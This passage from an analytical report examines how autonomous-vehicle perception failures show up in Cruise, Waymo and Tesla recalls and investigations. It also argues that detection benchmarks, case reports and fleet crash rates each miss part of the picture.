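Cruise wrote that the taxi had accurately tracked the woman before the other car hit her, and that it then "unavoidably struck her". The timeline supports the claim about tracking, but not the claim that the collision was unavoidable. Cruise also reported a map error that contributed to the dragging, in which the software didn't recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

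An ordinary detection test would probably not have revealed any of this. Two seconds of intermittent detection is about four nuScenes frames, and few test sets contain people lying on a bonnet or under a car. Deciding whether a collision came from the front or the side is also a separate task from object detection.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers only the decision to pull over, not the dropped track or the late braking. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, had been investigating whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians, and it closed the investigation with this recall.

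Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one per 400,000 to 4 million hours. This range includes Oboril and colleagues' target of one severe collision per million hours, so this one rare failure could account for all the severe collisions the target allows.

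### Waymo's pole, gates and school buses

On 21 May 2024, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), one condition for such a collision is that the perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object". The software had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the damage a collision would cause. A detection benchmark with a class for poles would count this one as found.

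The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, and recalled 672 vehicles. It didn't report how long the car had been detecting the pole.

The cause is less clear in the recall over gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to how the cars detected or responded to the barriers, but does not specify which problem caused each collision or how long any error lasted. If the cars failed to detect some of the chains, the nuScenes mAP could not have revealed it, because chains are not among its ten classes.

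The school bus recall concerns prediction and planning. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for buses with flashing red lights, then drove on too early. The software had determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. This first happened after an update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The behaviour led to 12 citations but no collisions, and Waymo had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025.

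A similar incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This was an operational failure, although the query suggests that the car's software was uncertain about the signals. A detection score would count the bus as detected regardless of how the software classified its signals.

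### Investigations and recalls in 2026

The clearest perception case in 2026 concerns Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage by Electrek, describes an NHTSA investigation into nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. By July it had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla had until 12 August to hand over internal documents about radar. Scoring perception separately in glare and fog might reveal such a weakness.

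Waymo's cases in 2026 are harder to attribute to perception:

- **Flooded roads.** On faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it may not be able to drive through, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In that situation, the response is at fault, not the detection.
- **Closed freeway lanes.** A June recall, recorded in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), covered 3,871 systems. Eleven more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. It then issued a second recall for all 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a lasting fix at the end of November. A car could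 make this mistake by missing traffic cones or by detecting them and misreading the layout.
- **Police hand signals.** On the same day, Waymo recalled the fleet because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. It had already corrected the software.
- **School buses.** On 9 November, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 fix had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the number of vehicles involved as 2,895.
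- **A child in Santa Monica.** In January, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo reported minor injuries, and Claims Journal mentioned no outcome in November. If the SUV hid the child from the sensors, the car's speed may matter more than its detector.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators examine errors that ended badly or attracted attention, so their cases can't show how often the same errors are harmless. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the cars drove themselves. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The software may have misclassified many of those pedestrians without consequences. Without a count of such errors, nobody can calculate how likely one is to cause a crash.

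Some incidents also go unreported. Many school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, but most roads have no similar cameras. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation in October 2025, so the agency thought there had probably been earlier, unreported incidents.

Companies also control much of the evidence. After its taxi dragged the woman, Cruise showed or tried to show regulators a video but didn't tell them about the dragging. Connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted its explanations of two fatal crashes in which its cars were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. A false alarm could make a car stop like that, but so could a planning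 error or a driver's action.

Recall reports rarely contain the data needed to evaluate a detector. In the Cruise and Waymo reports on the bus, the dragging, the pole and the gates, the cause field is blank or marked as not reported, although the defect descriptions partly explain the cause. None of the reports gives a miss rate or confidence values. The number of recalled vehicles includes every vehicle that had the software, whether or not it made the error.

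### Fleet crash rates

Fleet-wide crash rates include the uneventful miles that case reports leave out. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says its cars have injury crashes involving pedestrians at one twelfth of the human rate. If these comparisons use similar roads and conditions, they are much better evidence of overall safety than a handful of crashes.

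Crash rates don't measure how good the detector is, because they also depend on the planner, the maps, the remote assistants and the company's choice of roads. A cautious planner can make up for a mediocre detector. Crash rates also exclude dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as the 11 closed-lane incidents and the 12 school bus citations.

A change in one component also takes a long time to detect from a fleet's crash rate. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash per million miles, and perception errors cause a tenth of them. If an update doubled the crashes from perception errors, the overall rate would rise from 1 to 1.1 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% significance level, the company would need about 1.6 billion miles with each version, or about 16 years per version at two million miles a week.
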